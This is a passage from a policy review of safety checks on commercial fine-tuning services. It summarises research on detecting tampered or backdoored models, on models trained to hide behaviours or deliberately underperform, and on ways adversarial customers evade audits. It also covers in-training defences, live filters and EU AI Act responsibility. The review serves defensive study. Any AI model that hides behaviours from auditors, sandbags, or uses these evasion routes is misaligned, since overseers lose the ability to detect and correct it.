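Youstra and colleagues tested the probe on requests to a model already in use, but a provider deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know what the customer will ask. The provider could instead run the training file through the fine-tuned model and read the activations. The researchers suggest using the probe's scores to reject whole datasets or send them for review, but their accuracy figures don't show how well that would work.

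They also looked for other directions in the activations that reveal harm. After removing the direction the first probe used, they trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this many times. Each of the first 100 directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A provider therefore has many signals to check, but a probe that uses only one of them could miss harm that shows up in the others.

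### Newer methods compare the model with its base

In 2026, several groups tried to detect tampering by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model. This method suits fine-tuning services well because the provider always has a base model it trusts.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, runs the same prompts through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which splits the difference into simpler features, helps to filter out features that mostly reflect writing style. The score for a prompt x is the squared length of what remains:

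S(x) = ‖filtered(h_tuned(x) − h_base(x))‖²

Parekh tested a method that scores models for contamination using only 10 to 30 prompts, with no examples of harm and no generated text. Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless advice and trained four small models on it, the largest with about two billion parameters. In the main tests, on the smallest model, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly, even when the contaminated models' answers still looked normal. The method did not flag a model trained on a harmless legal persona. On one of the other models, a contaminated version scored higher than a clean one only about 82% of the time.

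A test that perfectly separates malicious from clean models in a small experiment could still flag mostly honest jobs when used by a large provider. Parekh flags models that score more than two standard deviations above the average for clean models, which should keep false positives below 2.5%. At 2.5%, a provider with 100,000 jobs would flag about 2,500 honest ones, and fewer than 4% of its flagged jobs would be malicious even if it caught every malicious job. The experiment compared medical models with other medical models, but a fine-tuning service would have to decide what counts as clean for each kind of customer, including insurers and florists.

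Looking inside the model may not be necessary. A simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities did as well as Parekh's method on a related task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar result for a two-stage method. The first stage compares the two models' next-token predictions on a list of tasks to find where training changed them most. The second samples answers on those tasks and looks for content that keeps appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the base model's. Using activations to choose the tasks worked no better than using the predictions. This method could find the assistant that keeps recommending one product, if the relevant task is on the list.

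Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that could be added to any of these models to make it describe its behaviour. They hoped the same adapter would work on models whose behaviours they did not already know.

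For nine models that hid harmful compliance behind an encoding, the adapter-based method produced five guesses per model, and one of the guesses was right in 57.8% of runs. The adapter was not trained on encoded text. Its output stated that the model would comply with harmful requests but didn't mention the encoding. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, an auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

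The 57.8% can't be compared with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%. All the models in these two tests had hidden behaviors, so the results include no false positive rate, and an agent on AuditBench gets ten guesses. Another test suggests that false reports are common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that were underperforming on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models that weren't. For now, the adapter would be more useful for giving an auditor ideas to check than for deciding whether to release a model. A provider would also have to train an adapter for each base model, but could then use it on every fine-tuning job for that model.

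### Customers who know about the detector

A malicious customer can read the same papers as the provider. Youstra and colleagues say that they did not test their probe against people who adapt to it. This is a serious gap, because the customer chooses the fine-tuning data, which shapes the activations the probe reads.

Egler and colleagues made some attempts to distract their auditor, but none worked. They still expect that a skilled adversary could do it, either with data the auditor can't understand or with text in the file written to influence its verdict. The models in AuditBench had been trained not to confess when questioned, which makes the adapter's 59% more impressive, but they had not been trained to resist this particular tool.

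Parekh tested three adaptations. Two had little or no effect. The third, a small LoRA adapter that restricted how far training could change the model, reduced how often the score ranked a contaminated model above a clean one from 100% to between 82% and 86%. Parekh argues that the restriction also limits how much harm the customer can train in. That may be true, but commercial services commonly train with adapters, so the test on which the detector performed worst may be the closest to ordinary practice.

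Customers can also try again after a job is rejected. If every malicious job had an independent 56.2% chance of being caught, someone who submitted three would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through. A provider can counter this by examining a customer's later jobs more closely after one fails an audit. The customer could avoid this scrutiny by opening a new account, unless the provider also verifies customers' identities.

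## Can safety be kept during training and after release?

A provider whose audits catch little more than half of adversarial jobs has good reason to limit the harm the rest can do. Because it runs the training, it can change how the model learns from a customer's file. It usually hosts the resulting model too, so it can check the model's answers in use. A change to the training suits a commercial service only if the model still refuses harmful requests afterward, whether the customer's data is hostile or ordinary, the model still learns the customer's task, and the training needs little extra computation.

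### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest change is to add the provider's own examples to the customer's file, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Training then reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α L_safety + (1 − α) L_task

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred, roughly 3% of the data, made the models' answers much less harmful and barely changed their scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000, a LLaMA model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds. Safety examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions.

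Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models, so they showed how to teach refusals rather than how to protect existing ones, and they did not test deliberate attacks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems mixed with openly harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 97.4% of harmful requests. Adding 1,000 safety examples cut this to 29.4%, which is still far too high for release.

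Mixing in safety examples did less to prevent accidental loss of refusals. Training on harmless database queries brought the rate to 28.5% without safety examples and 20.0% with them. Four times as much training raised these figures to 45.0% and 38.5%, so the safety examples slowed the loss without stopping it. The right α also varied by task, and the acceptable ranges for some tasks barely overlapped, so a service with thousands of customers could hardly tune it by hand for each one.

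The kind of safety example seems to matter more than the number. Zhang and colleagues also tested examples that begin with a harmful answer and then return to a refusal, an idea from Qi and colleagues. With 256 of these, the rate on the mixed maths data was 1.5%.

Against emergent misalignment, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed in ordinary helpful answers instead of refusals. A random selection helped only moderately and made the models less coherent. They then ranked the candidates by how much harder each was for deliberately misaligned models to predict than for the aligned one:

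score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under aligned model) / (loss under aligned model + ε)

The small constant ε stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, while one with losses of 1.05 and 1.0 scores about 0.05 and would do little to counteract a malicious persona. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and the researchers removed these because they made the models incoherent on general questions. The remaining answers gave the best overall result of the methods they compared.

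### Holding back changes to particular tokens

A provider can also leave the data alone and change the loss. Because the opening tokens largely decide whether an answer becomes a refusal, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that resists changes to them. It multiplies the ordinary training signal for token t by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_base)^βₜ)

Here p_base is the probability the base model gave the token, and p_new is its current probability. At the start of training the two are equal and the weight is 1. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely. With β at 2, the value Qi and colleagues use for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to 0.02 and further training barely raises the token's probability. With β at 0.1, their value for later tokens, the weight is still 0.89.

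The penalty worked well against openly harmful examples and also worked against two less direct attacks. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to take on an unconditionally obedient persona, its harmfulness rate was 79.5% with the ordinary loss and 8.1% with the penalty. For a model with a hidden trigger, the penalty reduced the rate when the trigger was present from 90.9% to 10.9%. The penalty reduced the gains from training most in mathematics, where Llama's improvement was about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been, while the improvement in Google's Gemma was no smaller.

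Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words wherever they occur in an answer. They compared a chat model with its pretrained version to find the 50 tokens, including "cannot" and "I", that had gained the most probability on harmful requests through safety training. Making these tokens likelier in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had little effect. Blocking the 50 tokens instead raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways of avoiding a harmful answer.

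Their method, PACT, adds a penalty to the customer's loss:

L = L_task + λ Σᵥ r(v) log( r(v) / q(v) )

The sum covers only the protected tokens, and training averages it over the positions in the answer. q comes from the model in training, while the target r comes from a frozen copy of the original model, with extra weight on the tokens that matter most to safety. The frozen copy also becomes less likely to refuse when given a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer from the customer's file. PACT therefore runs it a second time without the request and blends the two predictions. In one test, this step alone cut harmful answers from 51.5% to 10.5%.

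### Restricting the update

Another approach lets the customer's loss stand but removes the part of each training step that would damage refusals. Zhang and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of the customer's examples.
2. Compute the gradient on a single refusal example.
3. If their dot product is zero or positive, take the step as usual.
4. If it is negative, first remove the main directions of the refusal gradient from the customer's gradient.

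With only one direction to remove, the new gradient is

g′ = g_task − ( (g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖² ) g_safe

The conflicting gradients in the earlier example were (1, 2) for the task and (1, −1) for refusals. The formula changes the task gradient to (1.5, 1.5), whose dot product with the refusal gradient is zero. For a small step, the task loss falls by 4.5 times the step size instead of 5 times, so the customer loses a tenth of the progress on the task.

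Real models have many more directions, but refusals seem to depend on only a few of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the refusal gradient but only 45% of the maths gradient. A single refusal example was enough to identify most of these directions. The method kept harmful answers on the mixed maths data at 0%, with almost no loss in maths performance.

The calculation guarantees only that a very small step does no damage. Zhang and colleagues show that a step of size η can still raise the refusal loss by an amount that grows with η². This increase comes from the curvature of the refusal loss. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps roughly halves the bound on the total increase. Because the method recomputes both gradients at every step, it may catch such damage once the gradients conflict.

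The method also preserves the base model's faults. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 23.6% of the test requests before training on harmful data and 24.0% after protected training. On database queries the rate dropped to 4.2%. That drop could reflect a real gain in safety or a habit of refusing too much. The researchers measured usefulness by task scores and knowledge tests, which wouldn't reveal new refusals of safe requests.

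Safe LoRA, an older method, works on the finished adapter. It projects the customer's changes onto directions derived from the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version. Wang and colleagues compared it with PACT and the opening-token penalty on maths problems mixed with harmful examples. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers on one benchmark, followed by maths accuracy.

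| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 / 56.6 | 9.5 / 73.4 | 0.0 / 73.5 |
| Ordinary | 94.5 / 81.7 | 87.0 / 75.6 | 86.0 / 75.7 |
| Opening-token penalty | 80.0 / 56.0 | 78.5 / 77.6 | 42.5 / 78.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 44.5 / 73.7 | 9.0 / 72.9 | 57.0 / 78.7 |
| PACT | 29.5 / 80.9 | 0.0 / 75.8 | 14.5 / 79.8 |

On Qwen, the opening-token penalty failed to prevent most of the harm and kept the model from improving at maths. Safe LoRA preserved Llama's refusals but left the model slightly worse at maths than before fine-tuning. PACT did best overall, but with it Qwen still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests.

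These attacks use more harmful data than an honest customer would upload. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen to sort news articles by topic, with no harmful examples, ordinary training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 7% to 8%. PACT lowered it to 6% but also reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. An insurer that sorts letters might not think the safety gain is worth the lost accuracy.

### Keeping a bad persona from forming

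A model can develop emergent misalignment and still refuse harmful requests, so protecting refusals may not prevent it. One broad remedy is to penalise every difference between the new model's predictions and the base model's during training. Kaczér and colleagues found that this prevented emergent misalignment but also made it harder for the model to learn an artificial arithmetic task that required very different answers from the base model's. With LoRA, the provider can get the base model's predictions by running an additional pass with the adapter switched off, which needs little extra memory.

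Persona vectors target the unwanted trait more directly. The provider asks a model the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system message and records its internal state as it answers. The persona vector e is the difference between the two averages. During training, the provider adds a multiple of it to the internal state h:

h′ = h + αe

A provider can try to make a model safer by adding a vector for an evil trait during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Because the weights don't have to learn the trait, it should disappear when the provider removes the vector after training.

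The direction of steering during training affects misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. That result comes from a single training run on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it is what the textbook explanation would predict.

Kaczér and colleagues found persona vectors excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the vector could stop the model from learning its task at all. It also partly blocked narrow misbehaviour a customer might legitimately want, such as flawed code for a security class. Inoculation prompting, which replaces the vector with a system message used during training that tells the model to be malicious, had similar limits. It worked well on a model with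 32 billion parameters and less well on one with 7 billion.

Concept ablation, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a chosen direction d from the internal state throughout training. If d has length 1, the model computes with

h′ = h − (h · d) d

The model can't use that direction during training, so it has to learn the task in some other way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether blocking a direction this way removes the traces that the subject of the training data leaves in a model's internal state. The traces shrank modestly, and much remained in every model. Removing one direction therefore need not remove everything associated with it, though the paper did not test harmful conduct. Choosing the direction is also risky, since removing the wrong one from a finished model made misalignment worse in the experiment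 by Li and colleagues.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise particular features instead of deleting them. They first looked for features that could make a normal model misaligned when strengthened and repair a misaligned one when weakened. For each such feature k, they added this to the training loss:

λ × max(0, zₖ − zₖ,base)²

The penalty applies only when a feature becomes more active than in the base model or, for features that weaken as misalignment develops, less active. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on deliberately bad advice in several fields. Averaged over six fields, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Features found using financial advice also worked in the other fields, so a provider might need to search for features only once for each base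 model.

The misalignment came back with prolonged training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. Penalizing more features might delay this, but it would also constrain more of what honest customers want to teach the model.

### Cost, and how far the results carry over

Zhang and colleagues compared methods that act before, during and after fine-tuning on the same mixture of maths problems and harmful examples:

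| Method | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.9% | 1.26 |
| Hardening beforehand (Vaccine) | 27.4% | 80.5% | 2.85 |
| Mixing in 1,000 safety examples | 29.4% | 82.7% | 1.66 |
| Mixing in 256 recovery examples | 1.5% | 83.6% | 1.98 |
| Removing conflicting directions | 0.0% | 84.7% | 1.61 |
| Repair afterwards (EnchTable) | 5.4% | 84.0% | 2.17 |

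Every method improved on the base model's maths accuracy of 76.7%, so the customer still got some benefit. Removing conflicting directions added about 28% to the computing time. That seems acceptable, although it would be expensive over many thousands of jobs.

Hardening is practical because the provider does it before customers send any data, so it requires no access to their files and no change to later jobs, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains. But Vaccine lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69.2% to 63.0%, and every customer's model would have a similar loss, including those of customers whose data posed no risk.

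Both comparisons come from researchers whose own method performed best. They may have tuned that method more carefully than the others, and the opening-token penalty looked better in its inventors' tests than in Wang and colleagues' test. Figures for emergent misalignment are even harder to compare across papers because, as Domingues and colleagues note, the measured rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training set-up.

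The amount of training also matters. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some defences fail within a few passes through data containing harmful examples, and that its own method lasted far longer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defences from different stages against each other. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks at another, and success depended on the model.

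The main experiments on these training methods used open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and mostly tested attacks that the researchers had chosen in advance. A malicious customer who knew the method could design data to evade it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's service already uses any of these methods.

### Filters on live requests and answers

After release, the provider can run a separate classifier on every request and answer. The customer's fine-tuning doesn't change this classifier's weights. The classifier can also catch behaviour that a release test might miss. If a model misbehaves in response to a secret trigger, someone has to send the trigger to get the harmful answer, and the classifier checks both. Egler and colleagues suggest adding such moderation to their audits but did not test it.

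Even a weak filter can help detect misuse over many requests. If it catches 30% of harmful answers and its errors are independent, a person who gets ten harmful answers has a 97% chance of triggering at least one flag (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million harmless letters would also produce about 1,000 flags. The provider would therefore have to judge an account by its rate of flags, and allow for higher rates from businesses whose letters describe assaults.

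The chances of catching each request aren't independent if the classifier can't decode the text, because it will miss a customer's thousandth request just as it missed the first. Adding a probe of the model's internal state, like Youstra and colleagues', would catch some of the requests the classifier misses.

A provider can also agree to relax its filters for a customer. Microsoft's configurable settings make sense for an organisation that needs to classify violent text, but if the model has been fine-tuned, a relaxed filter leaves little to stop harmful output from reaching users. The provider's filter also offers no protection if the customer can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

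Providers pay for filtering as long as the model is in use, whereas they pay for most changes to training only once. Filtering may also require the provider to keep or review confidential conversations, which some businesses will not accept.

### Limits on customers, models and settings

Identity checks and account reviews make repeated attempts harder, though they don't examine the model. Suppose the provider closes an account after the first detected job and the customer can't return under another name. If an audit catches 56.2% of malicious jobs, the customer has a 44% chance of getting at least one through before being caught, compared with 82% for a customer who can make three attempts even if some are detected. Closing accounts automatically would expel many honest customers, so a person should review each case first.

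These checks don't prevent accidental loss of refusals or detect tampered data, because in those cases the customer is who it claims to be. They can also fail if a criminal uses a stolen account or pays a legitimate business to place the order. Strict checks put small firms and independent researchers at a disadvantage because they have less of a track record.

Offering only older or smaller base models limits the harm any customer can do, but it gives legitimate customers worse results. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 only to selected customers, a compromise that keeps a capable model available to them. Caution about reinforcement fine-tuning seems reasonable because persona vectors, which work well in supervised training, can make reinforcement learning fail.

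A provider can also cap the number of passes through the data or the size of the training steps, because longer training and larger steps tend to weaken refusals. The cap must cover a model's whole history, since customers can start a new job from a fine-tuned model. Suppose each round raises the rate of harmful answers by two percentage points, and the provider blocks any rise of more than three. If it compares each version only with the previous one, five rounds can add ten points without being blocked. Comparing every version with the original base model would catch the rise in the second round, when it reaches four points.

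### Harm without a forbidden topic

If the insurer's model sends too many letters from one district to the fraud team, filters for violence or hate won't flag its answers, because each is only the name of a category. Training that protects refusals won't help either, because the letters don't call for any. The bias also may not involve a malicious persona, and the insurer would pass any identity check.

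Poor medical or financial advice is only slightly easier to catch, because a filter would have to check whether the advice is correct, not just identify the subject. An assistant that favours one company's product may give sensible advice in every conversation, so that the bias is visible only across thousands of them.

A provider or customer could look for such patterns by changing one detail at a time. The insurer could take 1,000 letters, replace only the district in each, and compare how often the base and fine-tuned models choose the fraud team. If changing the district made a large difference only in the fine-tuned model, that would be good evidence that training had introduced the bias. The provider could run the same test, but would first need to know what the product is for and which details should make no difference.

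## Who is harmed by an altered model, and who is responsible?

The insurer knows what its letter-sorting model is for, and the provider knows how it trained the model, but a policyholder whose claim goes to the fraud team knows neither. Most people whom an altered model could harm are in the same position. The reason the model changed determines what they can notice and who could protect them.

### Who is exposed

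A customer who trains away a model's refusals to get help with fraud or malware mainly endangers people who never use the model. These people see a convincing message or an infected computer, with nothing to link it to a fine-tuning job. The customer won't complain, because the model does what they wanted. Usually only the provider can step in before the harm occurs, by rejecting the training data, blocking a model that fails a safety test, or noticing the harmful requests once the model is running.

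A customer that trains an assistant to steer people towards a product or an opinion endangers its own users. Each answer can look sensible, so a user can't detect the bias from one conversation. The fine-tuning provider has little reason to look for it, since the model still refuses the requests it should. A journalist or regulator could find the bias by asking the product the same question several hundred times, varying one detail.

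An honest customer whose training data has been tampered with is a victim, but its model can also harm others. The customer's own tests may miss the problem, especially if the model misbehaves only after a trigger that the customer doesn't know. The customer and whoever supplied the data are best placed to check where the examples came from. But if several customers buy the same dataset, only the fine-tuning provider could notice the same odd behaviour in all their models, and only if its confidentiality terms let it compare them.

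When an honest customer accidentally weakens a model's safety, the customer's users are again at risk. The provider and the customer would both want to fix the fault, but each may assume that the other has checked for it. The provider may consider the customer responsible for its own product, while the customer may assume the product is safe because it passed a release test.

### A health adviser that became less cautious

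Suppose a company sells a health-advice app under its own name. It fine-tunes a hosted model on several thousand answers that its nurses gave by phone. The answers are short, friendly, medically correct and mostly reassuring. In these calls, the nurses almost never told anyone to get help at once, because the switchboard had already sent urgent callers to an ambulance service.

Suppose an app that uses a fine-tuned model handles 200,000 conversations a month, and in 1% of them the user describes symptoms that need urgent care. The base model failed to tell users they needed it in 2% of these cases, and the fine-tuned model fails in 6%. The number of people who get false reassurance rises from 40 a month to 120.

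A user sees a calm answer and the app's name, but doesn't know which model wrote the answer, that anyone fine-tuned that model, or what the base model would have written. Someone whose condition gets worse may blame the illness. The company sees conversation logs and perhaps satisfaction scores, which could improve because people like good news.

The provider has more information but may not find the fault either. The data it screens contains thousands of correct answers. Microsoft's release test covers violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate, but not a missing warning about chest pain. OpenAI tests for advice that breaks its policies, but a reassuring answer to an innocent question may not break any.

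The company could find the fault with a fairly small test. Sending each model about 370 messages describing urgent symptoms would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. Someone with medical knowledge would have to write the messages and check the answers. The provider could run the same test only if it knew what the app was for and which warnings mattered.

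Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend dividing the work this way, with the provider testing the base model on standard benchmarks and the customer testing the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. In one of their hypothetical cases, which resembles the health app, a chatbot gives harmful advice in sensitive conversations because its fine-tuning left out psychological warning signs.

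### Experiments and incidents

The evidence that fine-tuning can lead to such harms comes mainly from experiments. Qi and colleagues, Betley and colleagues, and Egler and colleagues altered the models and wrote the test questions themselves. Their results show what a customer could do through a real commercial service, but not how often customers do it or how many people get hurt. The developer's complaint that a fine-tuned model occasionally produced violent or discriminatory language is closer to ordinary use, but it is one unverified account and doesn't report an injury.

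A real chatbot incident may have nothing to do with fine-tuning by a customer. Hacker and Holweg describe a scenario in which a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of criminal misconduct, but they only assume for the sake of argument that the fine-tuning data caused the error. They also point to a 2025 case, publicised by the privacy group noyb, in which ChatGPT invented a child murderer, but ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, not a model altered by a customer.

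An incident counts as evidence about fine-tuning only if the model gave a harmful answer, a customer had fine-tuned it, and the base model would have given a better answer. Outsiders can often establish that the answer was harmful, but the provider and the customer hold the evidence for the other two conditions, and neither gains much by publishing it.

Public records are therefore more likely to miss accidental harm than criminal misuse. Providers look for criminals on their services and can report the accounts they close. Incident databases depend on someone recognising an incident, and the app user who waited too long to call an ambulance would probably not know there was anything to report. A lack of recorded cases would therefore be weak evidence that accidental harm is rare.

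### How much does the service add to open-weight models?

Stanford HAI argued in a 2024 brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. It advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models downstream and less on whether the weights are public. This raises the question of whether checks on a commercial service achieve much when anyone can modify an open-weight model without such checks.

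One view is that the service adds little to what a competent criminal can already do. They can train and run an open-weight model where no provider sees the data or the requests. On a commercial service, they have to open an account, upload training data that could be used as evidence against them, and send every later request through the provider's machines. The model the service offers may also be old.

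The opposing view is that a hosted model may be more capable than anything a criminal could download, and that the service removes the need for hardware and most of the skill. Which view is right about capability depends on two gaps. Let L be the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and A the number of months by which the hosted model that customers can fine-tune trails them. The service then gives a malicious customer a head start of

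L − A

months. An estimate of how far open models lag supplies only L, so it overstates what the service adds whenever the provider keeps its best models out of the fine-tuning service. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, which makes the model at least 28 months old by December 2026. If age is a fair guide to A, fine-tuning GPT-4o offers an advantage only if open-weight models are more than 28 months behind.

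If open-weight models are 12 months behind the best models, a hosted model that trails the best by six months would put a malicious customer six months ahead of the best open-weight model. A fine-tuning service therefore matters most when it includes recent models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash at Google or GPT-5 under Microsoft's restricted access. A single number of months is a crude measure, though, because open-weight models may have caught up on some tasks but not others.

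A hospital or bank that already buys software from Microsoft or Google may examine a model from the same supplier less closely than one its staff downloaded. Users may also trust an assistant more if its maker advertises that it is built on a well-known model, but fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour that earned the base model its reputation.

A provider's checks probably do the most good for honest customers and the people who use their products, since skilled criminals can avoid the checks by downloading an open-weight model such as Llama. An honest company doesn't choose a fine-tuning service to avoid checks, and its users are no safer just because criminals have an alternative. If the company moved to open weights, it might lose the provider's data screening and release test, and it would then depend entirely on its own testing.

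### What the contracts say about responsibility

Providers use their terms to make customers responsible for what they build. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, a customer must ensure that its products comply and is responsible for the people who use them. The policy forbids unlicensed medical, legal and financial advice, and automating consequential decisions in those fields without appropriate human oversight. It also forbids fully automated decisions that affect a person's rights in areas such as insurance.

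If the health company used this service, it would have to show that its app doesn't amount to unlicensed practice. The insurer could probably sort letters by subject, but it would be wise to have a person decide which claims to investigate for fraud.

Customers of Thinking Machines Lab must also tell their users about any known material limitations or risks. The word "known" weakens this duty, because a company that sent the 370 test messages and found the fault would have to disclose it, while one that never tested might have nothing to disclose. The policy does not expressly require testing, so a company may benefit from skipping it.

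Other developers' terms have varied widely. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that eight of them banned uses such as legal, medical and financial advice. A company in a restricted industry may still negotiate a private contract that lets it use the model. Regulators and the public could read the published policy and wrongly conclude that nobody uses the model in that field.

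Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a developer enforces its policy. According to figures that Klyman cites, only three of ten leading developers disclosed in 2023 how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. Klyman nevertheless expects the policies to deter some misuse, because most companies and individuals aren't bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody checks. This argument is reasonable for careless customers, but it gives little reason to think the policies will deter malicious ones.

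The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends contract terms that require customers to report modifications, supply documentation, accept audits and cover fines that their breaches cause. Many of these terms are less urgent for a hosted fine-tuning service, because the provider already has the training file and both the original and fine-tuned models. The provider usually lacks a description of the finished product and the results of the customer's own tests, so a clause requiring those would help it more.

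Contracts are a weaker tool for open-weight models. EU law exempts some free and open-source models from documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute them freely. Orrick warns that developers who add restrictions could lose this exemption, although the European Commission accepts proportionate terms that prevent significant risks to safety or fundamental rights.

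### When fine-tuning makes a customer a model provider

In the EU's AI Act, "provider" is a legal role that covers more than the company that runs a fine-tuning service. A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A system provider does the same with a finished product, such as the health app. Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the model provider, so it matters whether fine-tuning turns a customer into one.

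The Act doesn't settle when a customer who modifies a model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out the Commission's interpretation. A customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indication of such a change, so a customer generally becomes the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

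A common estimate for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to run the model and four to work out the corrections. Training only an adapter takes somewhat fewer.

If the base model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the line lies at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 2,000 letters averaging 500 tokens, a million tokens in all. One pass through the data takes about

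6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The line is more than five million times higher. To reach it with the same model, the insurer would need about 5.6 trillion tokens.

Customers often can't find out how much computation went into a closed model. In that case, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the base model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. Even the lower threshold is about 56,000 times the insurer's total. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether repeated modifications add up and advises companies to keep count, but the insurer would need tens of thousands of jobs like this one to reach the threshold.

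The European Commission's *General FAQ* says customers become model providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A customer that does become a provider must document only its own changes and new data, and must have a copyright policy and a public summary covering that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the customer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

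### A line that measures computation

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its danger. In 2023, ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a million tokens can do much more. Hacker and Holweg make this objection, citing emergent misalignment. They would keep the one-third compute threshold but add a structured assessment of the likely consequences, and treat the customer as a model provider if major risks were found. One of their examples of a small fine-tune that could qualify uses skewed demographic data for car insurance.

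A small business can apply the Commission's threshold in a minute, whereas assessing consequences takes expertise, and a malicious customer would not report itself. The extra duties also probably wouldn't have helped in either of the examples here. A copyright policy wouldn't reveal that the insurer's model sends too many letters from one district to the fraud team. Someone reading a summary of the nurses' answers would notice the missing emergencies only if they already suspected them.

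The guidelines call the one-third threshold an indicative criterion, so a much smaller modification could in principle count if it changed the model enough. The FAQ, however, presents the threshold as the condition itself. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

For hosted services, regulators first have to decide who modified the model. The European Commission wants this decided case by case, and says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a model is fine-tuned through an API. OpenAI runs the training and keeps the weights, so a regulator could conclude that OpenAI had modified its own model at the customer's request. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office, in which responsibility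 likewise depends on the level of modification and on operational control.

Hacker and Holweg argue against leaving these duties with the original provider, partly because the provider often doesn't know about the fine-tuning. That is true when a customer downloads Llama, but the argument is much less convincing when the provider has screened the customer's file, trained the model and tested it.

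Lawyers also disagree about who is responsible when a modification falls below the threshold. Orrick reads the rules as implying that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model, unless the customer markets that model under its own name. Another law firm, CMS, argues in *General-purpose AI models* that a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells the resulting product under its own brand is only a system provider and has no additional duties for the model.

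Hacker and Holweg think that a business offering "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as a model provider because the name suggests that it had a part in developing the model, but that it could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The distinction would be of little use to the health app's users, who see only a product name either way.

### Duties that apply to the finished product

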